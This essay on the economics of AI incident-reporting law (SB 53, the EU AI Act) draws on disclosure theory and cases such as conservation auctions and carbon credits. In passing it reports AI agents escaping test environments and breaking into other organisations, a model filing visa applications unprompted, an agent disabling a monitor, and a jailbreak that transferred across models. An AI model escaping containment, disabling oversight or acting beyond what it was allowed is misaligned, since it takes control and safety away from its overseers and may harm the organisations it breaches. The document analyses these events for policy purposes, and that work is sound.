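Landowners who narrowly won a conservation contract went on to crop eight percentage points less of their land than those who narrowly lost. Bidders offer about a third of their land on average, so the gap would have been roughly four times as large if every contract had taken land out of cultivation. Depending on the data and method, 21% to 31% of marginal winners conserved the land only because of the contract, and about three in four would have conserved it anyway. Aspelund and Russo found no sign of cheating in aerial photographs of more than 1,000 contracted fields, so cheating does not explain the result.

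The average bid for a conservation contract was $83 per acre per year. If one contract in four changes what the landowner does, the government pays about $332 for each acre-year of farming it stops. The average bidder offered 84 acres, so a typical contract costs about $7,000 a year, and each farm that changes its behaviour costs about $28,000. These figures are rough because they combine the average bid with the behaviour of bidders who only just won. The figure for the whole programme may well be higher, because landowners who ask for less are also less likely to change what they do because of the contract.

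Aspelund and Russo tested for that pattern in the 2016 auction, which rejected 82% of bidders, so they could see how a large group used its land without a contract. Rejected landowners who had asked for more money were more likely to farm the land. Those who had asked for little often left it uncultivated anyway, and many had presumably bid low because they already expected not to farm it. The offer attracts the participants who are worth least to the buyer, a problem economists call adverse selection, and an auction that rewards low bids makes it worse.

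The government could do better without learning any individual landowner's plans. Soil quality and the kind of contract a landowner chooses both predict who would have farmed. People who offer to plant or maintain trees are especially likely to have left their land unfarmed without a contract. Aspelund and Russo simulated a redesigned auction that used such predictions to score offers and awarded fewer contracts. It added an estimated $284 million in social gain per auction to the existing auction's $126 million, closing 41% of the gap between the existing auction and an ideal allocation. A theoretically superior auction that still ignored what landowners would otherwise do produced a slightly smaller gain than the existing one.

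### Baselines that a firm can inflate

Farmers in the conservation programme had little scope to change what the department believed about their plans, but some chemical plants had more. Making the refrigerant HCFC-22 produces a powerful greenhouse gas, HFC-23, as waste. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that gave credits for cutting emissions in developing countries, plants could destroy this gas to earn credits and sell them. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* quotes the carbon-market specialist Lambert Schneider as saying that each tonne destroyed earned thousands of credits.

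Credits under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) rested on the assumption that a plant would have produced the waste gas HFC-23 anyway. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) compared periods when plants could claim credits for destroying the gas with periods when they could not. Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits, so some of the reductions they sold were probably not real. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that waste gas at two Russian sites increased dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

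Even if a plant's records of gas produced and destroyed were accurate to the kilogram, they could have misled buyers of the credits. Schneider exposed the problem by finding a period when the incentive was missing.

### What AI developers say they would do

Companies that want to influence a proposed law often make claims about what they would do if it passed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Act became law in 2024, and OpenAI signed the code of practice that goes with it. The draft had changed between Altman's remark and the final vote, so OpenAI's later conduct does not show whether it would have left under the version he was criticising.

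OpenAI made a similar argument in California. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, warning that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving would not help, because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. If a prediction like Kwon's helps stop a bill, nobody tests it, so a company risks little by making it. The prediction could still be true, since some developers may have higher costs than others. Baron and Myerson's regulator has the same difficulty judging whether a firm that reports a high cost is telling the truth.

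Other claims are about what a company will do in the future. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. An official who read these promises in 2024 had no way to check whether a company would keep them once doing so became expensive.

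In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were racing ahead. If Anthropic was entirely sincere in 2023, as it may have been, the episode is more troubling for regulators than a lie would have been, because even a full inspection of the company at that time would have found people who meant what they had written.

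In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks, allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Publishing this clause is more candid than making an unconditional promise that a company might break under pressure, but it makes OpenAI's future safeguards depend on what a rival does and on how OpenAI judges the rival's protections. Officials trying to estimate the value of a binding rule would have to guess how often OpenAI would use the clause without the rule.

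The same uncertainty applies to SB 53. According to the law's findings, major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, though not all of them reported enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published some kind of framework before the law took effect. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. This suggests that much of what the law requires would have happened anyway.

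Anthropic also argued that, without the law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If so, SB 53 might have no effect in its first year but a large one by its fifth. The argument is plausible, and the 2026 revision of Anthropic's own policy shows that voluntary commitments can weaken under competition. But SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law neither requires such a promise nor sets the thresholds, which developers choose for themselves. It is therefore more likely to keep developers publishing frameworks than to preserve any particular safeguard in them.

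The law's provisions probably also differ in how much they changed what developers would otherwise have done. Developers published frameworks before they were required to, but they did not routinely send a state agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The duty to send those summaries therefore seems more likely to have changed what companies do, though that would not show that it has made anyone safer.

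A company's incentives can conflict. A developer has reason to say a rule would change little if it wants credit for its existing practices, and reason to say the rule would be ruinous if it wants to defeat it, but it would struggle to say both about the same provision. Armstrong and Sappington describe a similar effect in utilities. Suppose that firms with low running costs are known to have high fixed costs. A firm that overstates its running costs then implies that its fixed costs are lower than they are. In some cases the two effects offset each other so well that the regulator learns the firm's true costs without leaving it any excess profit. Legislators can make some use of this by asking developers, before they know whether the answer will help or hurt them, which parts of a bill they already comply with.

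### Evidence about conduct that has not happened

Even an honest incident or capability report records only what a firm did under the conditions that actually applied. In Aspelund and Russo's terms, it is like a photograph of a field under contract, which shows the grass the contract requires but not whether the field would otherwise have been planted with corn. Similarly, OpenAI's logs cannot show what it would have done under other conditions when it paused training after the July breach.

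Internal documents can help show what a company would have done without a rule. If a company approved the budget for a monitoring system months before anyone proposed a rule requiring one, the rule probably did not cause the system. A memo proposing to drop the system if a bill failed would suggest that the company was keeping it because of the bill. These documents are better evidence than a letter to a legislature because they were not written to persuade policymakers. But they record only intentions, and a company that expects a subpoena may be careful about what it writes down.

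Regulators can learn more by making firms act on what they know. A menu of contracts does this by offering options that appeal to different kinds of firm. Suppose a firm could install half of the earlier safeguard, worth 7, at half the cost, and that this half would provide 5.5 of the benefit. The regulator offers slightly more than 4 for the full safeguard or 3 for the half. A firm with a full cost of 2 makes a little over 2 on the full version and exactly 2 on the half, so it installs the full version. A firm with a full cost of 6 would lose money on the full version but breaks even on the half. The public gains almost 3 from the low-cost firm and 2.5 from the high-cost firm, or nearly 2.75 on average, which is more than it would gain from a single offer of 2. The regulator also learns each firm's cost from its choice, although the low-cost firm still collects a rent.

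A firm's choice from a menu can also reveal something about what it would otherwise do, as choices of tree-planting contracts did in the farm auctions. The closest thing in AI law may be the choice of whether to sign the EU's code of practice. The AI Office can presumably infer something about Meta's costs or intentions from its refusal to sign. But nobody designed the choice to sort companies by what they would otherwise do, so the refusal is hard to interpret. An agency could design a more informative choice, for example by offering fewer inspections to developers that run approved monitoring on all internal tests. Developers that found the monitoring cheap would tend to accept. To learn which of them were already doing it, the agency would have to check before announcing the offer.

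Staggered start dates allow the kind of comparison Schneider made of the chemical plants. If a duty reaches some firms or activities before others, the rest show what happens without it. The existing laws happen to allow some comparison of this kind. The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, so the AI Office could compare reports from before and after to see what the threat of a fine adds. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the other two states will not. Unfortunately, the same few companies fall under nearly all of these laws. A developer that improves its testing to satisfy Illinois is unlikely to keep a worse version for California, and it may well make the improvement before the deadline.

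Comparing developers just above the American threshold of 10^26 training operations with those just below it would be less reliable than a similar comparison around the cut-off in the farm auctions. Landowners did not know where the cut-off would fall, whereas a developer knows exactly where the threshold is and can plan a training run to stay under it. Small numbers are a problem here too. The average farm auction had more than 36,000 bidders, but with only a handful of developers, any difference between the two groups could easily come from a single company's habits.

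Cruder comparisons are still useful. If one developer says that a test would delay its release by three months, and a rival of similar size completed the same test in three weeks, officials have good grounds to doubt the claim, or at least to ask what is different. Officials should choose the comparison themselves. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared forests in projects that sell credits for preventing deforestation with similar forests elsewhere. Most of the projects had reduced deforestation, but together they had claimed 10.7 times as much as independent estimates could justify. Part of the reason was bias in how projects selected their comparison areas. Swinfield and colleagues conclude that certification should take place after the event, against a credible estimate of what would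 have happened without the project.

Outsiders learn much more from a conditional promise once its condition is met. Anthropic had said that it would apply stricter protections, called ASL-3, once a model might substantially help someone trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 it concluded that it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, and released the model with those protections. Outsiders learned something about how Anthropic treats a commitment when keeping it costs money. They also learned that the terms could change, because eight days before the release Anthropic had revised its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered some kinds of sophisticated insider.

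A regulator could make such tests stronger by having companies fix the condition and the required response in advance, and by having someone else decide whether the condition has been met. The penalty also matters. Garrett and Panova (2026), in *Regulating investments when both costs and need are private*, model a firm that knows more than its regulator about both the cost of an investment and the chance that it will be needed. Their main example is an electricity network deciding whether to strengthen the grid for wind farms that may never be built. Everyone eventually finds out whether the investment was useful. If the regulator could impose unlimited losses on a firm whose investment proved useless, the firm would have no reason to misstate the need, so its private knowledge about need would do no harm. If the regulator must protect the firm from any loss, and the firm knows much more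 about need, every type of firm can collect a rent, and some invest in things they know will probably go to waste.

Limited penalties cause a related problem with AI developers, even though no regulator guarantees their profits. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies with yearly revenues above $500 million. If delaying a release would cost a developer far more than the fine, officials can learn little about what it will do from its promise to delay. OpenAI's clause on rivals may provide a better test, because a rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards would probably be public. Officials could then see whether OpenAI relaxed its own protections and, if so, whether it announced the change as promised.

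## The case that mandatory reporting closes much of the gap

Supporters of mandatory reporting base their case on plain facts, such as what a model scored on a test, what went wrong along the way and which safeguards were running. They can concede that no report will show what a developer would have done under different rules. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of this case, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) made a fuller one. Governor Newsom requested the California report in the month he vetoed SB 1047, and legislators wrote SB 53 to put its recommendations into law.

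### What developers disclose by choice

Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on the information they made public. The average score was 47% for the risks of their models, 31% for measures to reduce those risks and 15% for the effects of models in use. These scores predate SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, so they mostly reflect what developers chose to reveal.

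Companies also differed in how much they disclosed about incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists formal incident response plans at OpenAI but no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, though the company may have had one that it did not publish.

Kolt and colleagues point out that developers have reason to withhold information, since a report can expose trade secrets, harm the company's reputation and invite lawsuits, and all of this is worse if rivals stay quiet. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, similarly complain that companies that volunteer information under the present system face more scrutiny than companies that don't. Their own article is an example, because OpenAI's published summary of the July breach let them ask how hard the test environment was to escape, how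 long detection took and whether staff had seen anything similar before. A rival that had kept an incident secret would not have faced these questions.

Developers sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily. Hoefer notes that Anthropic told the government about its model's visa applications and several other unintended actions during testing. The model filed the applications in May and August, and the public heard about them in October. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

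### Why silence should give a firm away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that under certain conditions firms will disclose nearly everything without a law requiring it. The firm with the best news discloses first, which makes the remaining firms look worse, so the firm with the next-best news discloses too, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling.

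The argument assumes that a firm can withhold information but cannot lie about it, because outsiders can check whatever it discloses. It also assumes that disclosure is free and that everyone knows the firm has the information.

Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers and officials know the five scores but not which developer got which. They treat any developer that withholds its score as if it had the average score of all the developers withholding theirs.

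| Scores of the silent developers | Average | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Every developer except the one with the worst score has now disclosed its score, so outsiders can work out the last one. If AI companies behaved like this, a reporting law would add very little.

### When silence could mean nothing happened

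Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has any information to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that voluntary disclosure is then incomplete, because a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for a firm with no news.

The outcome changes if there are also five developers that never ran the test. Outsiders would guess 50 for each if they knew it was untested, but they cannot tell these developers apart from those that ran the test and are hiding the result. The developers that scored 90 and 70 still disclose their scores. The remaining group averages 42.5, so the developer that scored 50 discloses too. That leaves the developers that scored 30 and 10 hidden among the five untested ones, in a group that averages about 41. Both look better by staying silent than by disclosing, while their bad results lower outsiders' estimate of each untested developer from 50 to about 41.

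Harm from disclosure has a similar effect. Suppose each of the original five developers would lose the equivalent of 15 points by disclosing, through legal exposure or lost secrets. The developer with 30 would gain only 10 points by distinguishing itself from the developer with 10, so it would say nothing.

Events in the summer of 2026 fit Dye's account much better than Grossman's and Milgrom's. Until July, a developer's silence about escaping agents could have meant that none had escaped, that staff had missed an escape, or that the company was keeping one quiet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) write that the incidents at other firms had not been "previously discovered or disclosed".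 It matters a great deal to a regulator whether a firm missed an incident or kept it quiet, and outsiders could not tell which from the firm's silence.

A fairly small duty can restart the unravelling. If the law only required each developer to state whether it had run the test, outsiders could separate the two silent developers with results from the five without. The two would average 20, and the developer with 30 would want to speak. A duty to report the result as well would also deal with cases where speaking is costly. (Sceptics reply that some developers would then avoid running the test.)

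### What changes when everyone must report

Requiring every frontier developer to file reports removes most of the penalty for being the only candid firm, because readers can compare a company that reports six incidents with one that reports five. Kolt and colleagues also suggest ways to get this effect without a law. Developers could jointly commit to reporting and pay a deposit, which they would recover in stages by reporting in good faith. Only developers that contributed information would receive it from others. These are sensible ideas, but a developer that expects a lot of bad news can decline to join more easily than it can avoid a statute.

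A legal duty also lets the state punish developers that fail to disclose. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments that it had committed to publishing, including assessments of loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's view that this may have broken SB 53. Before 2026 such a failure would only have embarrassed the company. Now the attorney general can seek a fine, which may not deter OpenAI, and can ask a court to decide what the company had to disclose to the public, which may matter more.

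The threat is weaker when nobody outside the company knows there was anything to report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance and relying on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project could spot a missing public document, but it would have had a much harder time spotting a missing incident report, because those are confidential.

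Reports from different companies are also more useful when combined. Models from different developers often share weaknesses, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which a method of bypassing one language model's safeguards also worked on many others. An agency that received the same odd report from three companies could warn a fourth. Voluntary collections do a poor job of revealing these shared weaknesses. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harms from models already in use and left out near misses and vulnerabilities.

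Kolt and colleagues would divide the information by audience. Only governments would receive details of training methods, data and computing power. Information about incidents, test results and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts, with the commercial details removed. This only works if the reports are comparable, which is presumably why *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page from Cal OES, the office that receives California's reports, calls for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

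### Acting too early or too late

Supporters also point to a problem with the timing of regulation. A government that regulates AI on thin evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but one that waits for strong evidence may act only after the harm has happened. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which brought together 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma".

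Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show how delay can cause harm. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and compromised 5% to 10% of the internet within a day. Policymakers dealt with such incidents case by case, and by the time the internet had become a commercial network, its insecure foundations were very hard to replace.

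A reporting duty eases the dilemma because it commits a government to little. If the risks turn out to be small, legislators can repeal the duty, and companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork. If the risks are large, officials will have a record on which to base a stricter rule. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a law that generates evidence for later policies and should not itself be final.

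The events of 2026 suggest that evidence of this kind does move policy, although some critics of AI law see this approach as a recipe for delay. In November, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments, California's government recommended much stronger rules. However, existing reporting duties did not bring the recent incidents to light, which is awkward for supporters of mandatory reporting. GovAI notes that the public learned of them through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had broken into, and AI developers' own announcements.

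Bommasani and colleagues gave the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53 its name, and they base the case for verification on the history of tobacco and oil. Cigarette companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they argue that a regulator needs a way to check what companies say.

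California has since started to supplement reporting with independent checks. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

### The wider duties that supporters now want

Few supporters defend the current triggers. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law triggered only by deaths or a billion dollars of damage would mostly produce reports of events the government has already seen on the news. They also find the deception category circular, since officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the episode shows greater risk, until they have the details that a report would contain. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. For other events, they would base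 the trigger on whether the event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and safeguard failures might qualify.

GovAI would add near misses, and would cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. Near misses are more common than harmful incidents, and people can learn from them with less harm, but they are hard to define in a statute. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a definition but says the definition is not ready for practical use. Nearly any error by an agent with internet access could have caused harm under some circumstances. A workable rule would probably have to list particular events, such as an agent leaving its test environment or switching off a monitor.

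A report is also of limited use if the evidence behind it is gone. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep after an incident or what investigation should follow. GovAI wants rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions, and mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had fixed them.

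For models in internal use, supporters want reports at regular intervals. As METR has noted, a developer that has to report only when it releases a model has reason to rush its assessment before the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They would also ask what share of the company's computing for running models goes to internal ones, how far ahead of the public versions those models are, and roughly how many employees can use them. Because some of these figures would help a competitor, they would have developers send the sensitive ones to regulators or trusted third parties and publish summaries or delayed versions.

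Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have a narrow power to revise these requirements by regulation. An event that causes alarm in 2026 may be well understood by 2028, and legislatures are slow to take old items off a list. They would also give officials investigative powers, because no form can cover every question a serious incident will raise.

Matias and Zhang want to extend reporting beyond frontier developers, and call for independent incident reporting on open models and AI agents. They point to a demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a worm that adapts as it spreads, and frontier developers would have had nothing to report about it.

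California's November recommendations include part of this programme and go well beyond it. They would expand incident reporting, but also let the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout development, order the emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement them. If he succeeds, reporting will become one part of a much stricter system, and officials will use the reports to decide when to use their other powers.

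### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI, which is subject to SB 53, has also called for the law to be strengthened. On 21 August 2026 its global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes.

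OpenAI asked that developers be required to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the July breach, but it would probably not cover the visa applications, which involved a public form, or an agent that disabled a monitor inside OpenAI.

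OpenAI's request for more regulation drew suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes an interview with Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who said that a large company like OpenAI may be able to absorb the costs of new rules while its competitors may not. OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its own security, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule that made its rivals do the same would cost OpenAI relatively little and could slow them down.

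I doubt that anyone outside OpenAI can determine its motive. The economics does not help, because a company that sincerely wants better safeguards but fears losing ground to competitors would also have reason to ask for a law that binds them all. The content of the rule is easier to judge. Monitoring and security are expensive, so there is some reason to suspect rules that require them, but much less reason to suspect reporting rules. SB 53 already spares smaller developers its heavier duties, and legislators could do the same with any new duties.

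### How heavy is the burden?

The California State Assembly's committee analysis of SB 53 called the bill a "light-touch approach", and supporters use that lightness to argue that more kinds of event should trigger a report. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover many kinds of event if the reports are short, and can require long reports only for narrow categories. In an emergency, a developer would file a simple notice, deal with the problem, and send a full account once the incident was over or when officials asked for it. Less urgent events could wait for a periodic report.

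Bommasani and colleagues add that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so handing it over costs much less than creating it. Governments can cut the cost further by avoiding duplicate forms and asking only for information they can act on. American courts are also more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if it covers uncontroversial facts and is not unduly burdensome, which is a reason to ask for test results and dates rather than a developer's opinion of its own safety.

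These are arguments, though, and few costs have been measured. Neither Kolt and colleagues nor Arnold and Llerena estimate what a report would cost. The large costs that OpenAI describes are for security work. Charnock and colleagues say some benchmarks for internal models take substantial computing power and careful preparation, but note that developers already publish such scores when they release a model.

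As a rough estimate, a developer that employed ten people full-time on reporting, at $500,000 each, would spend $5 million a year. That is about 1% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold for large developers, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Governments would have costs too. Kolt and colleagues say that an agency receiving these reports needs secure systems, technical staff who can interpret them, legal authority to respond, and independence from the companies, and that building all this will take considerable time and talent.

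The estimate covers roughly the current kind of paperwork. GovAI's programme would cost a good deal more because it includes preserved data, outside investigators and follow-up inspections. It reserves independent investigations for sufficiently serious events, so its cost would depend heavily on where officials set that threshold and how often agents crossed it.

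## The case that mandatory reporting moves the problem

Sceptics of mandatory reporting worry that the duty will change what a company finds out and how it describes its findings, effects that estimates of staff and paperwork costs leave out. A developer might run fewer tests so that it has fewer results to report. It might describe events so that they fall outside the legal definition, or send officials so much material that they miss the important parts. It could do all of this legally, and officials could end up knowing little more than before.

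### Why a firm might prefer not to know

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that choose whether to investigate the dangers of what they sell. Each firm makes a different product, which does some amount of harm to its buyers. At the start nobody knows the amount, though everyone knows how likely each amount is. The firm can pay to find out, and the cost of finding out differs from firm to firm. A firm that pays learns the harm exactly and can prove it to customers, for instance by having a reputable outsider vouch for the test. In the simplest version, the firm owes nothing to injured customers. (If it had to compensate them for all the harm, mandatory and voluntary disclosure would come to the same thing.)

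When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders can't distinguish a firm that withholds a bad result from one that never tested, as in Dye's account. A test therefore has option value, because the firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one.

A duty to disclose makes the test worth less to the firm in two ways. The firm can no longer bury a bad result. And a firm that has not tested no longer looks suspicious, because customers know that any firm with a result would have had to publish it. In symbols:

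Value of a test under voluntary disclosure = E[max(π(h), π(s))] − π(s)

Value of a test under mandatory disclosure = E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

Here h is the true harm, π(x) is the firm's profit when customers expect harm x, and E is the average over all possible test results. When disclosure is voluntary, s is the harm customers expect from a silent firm. Because some silent firms are hiding bad results, s is higher than the average harm E[h], so π(s) is lower than π(E[h]). The voluntary formula starts from a larger amount and subtracts a smaller one, so testing is worth more to the firm when disclosure is voluntary. A firm whose testing cost lies between the two values will test only if it may withhold the result.

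Two of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical examples show that society can be better off under either rule. In both, 90% of customers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The product causes harm of either 4 or 6 and costs nothing to make. Testing it would cost half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1. Welfare is the product's value to customers minus the harm and the cost of testing.

| | Harm is probably low (80% chance of 4) | Harm is probably high (25% chance of 4) |
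|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Value of a test to the firm, mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Who tests, voluntary disclosure | Firms with cheap tests | Firms with cheap tests |
| Who tests, mandatory disclosure | Firms with cheap tests | Nobody |
| Welfare, voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |
| Welfare, mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.15 |

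When harm is probably low, the reporting duty more than halves the value of a test, but the value stays just above the low price of 0.2. The same firms test as before, and customers now learn about bad results as well as good ones. When harm is probably high, the value drops below 0.2 and all testing stops.

The second example is a weaker argument against AI reporting than it looks. Voluntary disclosure does better there because some firms discover that their products are safer than people feared, publish that result and sell to more customers. Firms keep the bad results hidden, so the extra tests would not give officials watching for dangerous capabilities the results they most want. Sceptics could answer that a developer that privately discovers a danger may fix it. That is plausible, but firms in the model cannot change a product after testing it.

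Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the authority can tell, at least some of the time, whether a firm has a test result. They argue that the state, unlike a private auditor, can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. If the authority could never tell, a firm with a bad result would claim that it had not tested. The duty to disclose would then do little to discourage testing, but it would also reveal little. If California's complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas is right, their assumption is optimistic. Even if the state detected half of all hidden results, the expected penalty under SB 53 would be at most $500,000 per violation.

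Lawmakers face the same tension when they design rules for their own officials. Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* describes a frequent trade-off between making the best use of information once someone has it and giving people a reason to gather it.

### A bank with two risk models

When an official can forbid a project, the firm has another reason not to learn too much about it. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) studies this problem in banking, where regulators rely on risk models that the banks build themselves.

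In their example, a bank has 1 in cash, some other assets and a debt of 1. It can put the cash into a project that returns 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success and the value of the other assets depend on which of four equally likely states the world is in.

| State | Chance of success | Other assets | Value of the project | Shareholders' gain, debt of 1 | Shareholders' gain, debt of 0.8 |
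|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The regulator cares about the project's value, which is its expected return minus its cost. The shareholders care about their own gain, which exceeds that value in some states because lenders bear part of any loss. In state 2, for instance, the project fails 60% of the time, leaving the bank with 0.3 to pay a debt of 1. The lenders' expected loss is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the shareholders gain 0.22 from a project worth −0.2.

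The bank can build a precise model that identifies the state, or a crude one that only separates state 1 from the rest. The regulator allows the investment if the project looks worthwhile on average, given the models' results. Without any model, the regulator refuses because the project's average value across all four states is negative.

Suppose the regulator sees every model the bank builds. With the precise model, the bank may invest only in state 4, and its shareholders gain 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15 on average. With the crude model, the regulator cannot tell states 2, 3 and 4 apart, and allows investment in all three because their average value is slightly positive. The shareholders then gain (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.185 on average, so the bank prefers the crude model, even though the project's expected value under it is only (−0.2 − 0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.05.

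Now suppose the regulator sees only what the bank chooses to show. The bank builds both models and shows the crude one. It gets permission for states 2, 3 and 4, then uses the precise model privately to stay out of state 3, where its shareholders would lose money. Limiting what the regulator sees doubles the project's expected value to (−0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.10, although a regulator with full knowledge of the state would have secured 0.15.

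If the bank's debt is 0.8, the conclusion reverses. Shareholders bear more of any loss, so they get only (0.10 − 0.20 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.125 from the crude model, less than the 0.15 they get from the precise one. The bank builds the precise model even though the regulator will see it, and the project yields the full 0.15.

The difference comes from how much the bank itself needs the information. With a debt of 1, investing in both middle states without it brings shareholders a combined gain of 0.14 before averaging, so they lose little by remaining uninformed. With a debt of 0.8, the same uninformed investment loses them 0.10.

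In their general model, Leitner and Yilmaz find that a regulator should monitor less than fully only when the firm's private gain from information is in a middle range. When the gain is very high, the firm investigates even under full monitoring. When it is very low, the firm would investigate only if the regulator monitored very little, and the regulator would then learn too little to make that worthwhile.

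AI developers differ from the bank in two ways. A bank without a model cannot invest, but a developer that has skipped a test can often still release its product, so it may have less reason to produce even crude information. But the bank is hiding its knowledge from a regulator who can stop its project, while SB 53 gives California no power to block an AI model, so a developer there has less to lose from an alarming result. California's November recommendations would add a power to order emergency shutdowns. If developers respond as the bank does, officials could act on more of what they learned, but developers would have a stronger reason to keep their tests crude.

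### How much developers need to know for themselves

Frontier developers need some safety information for commercial reasons. A company selling a coding model has to know how well the model writes and repairs software, and similar skills help a model attack software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released in February, gives results from three kinds of hacking test: competition problems, known flaws in real web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level of cyber capability in its framework, but applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

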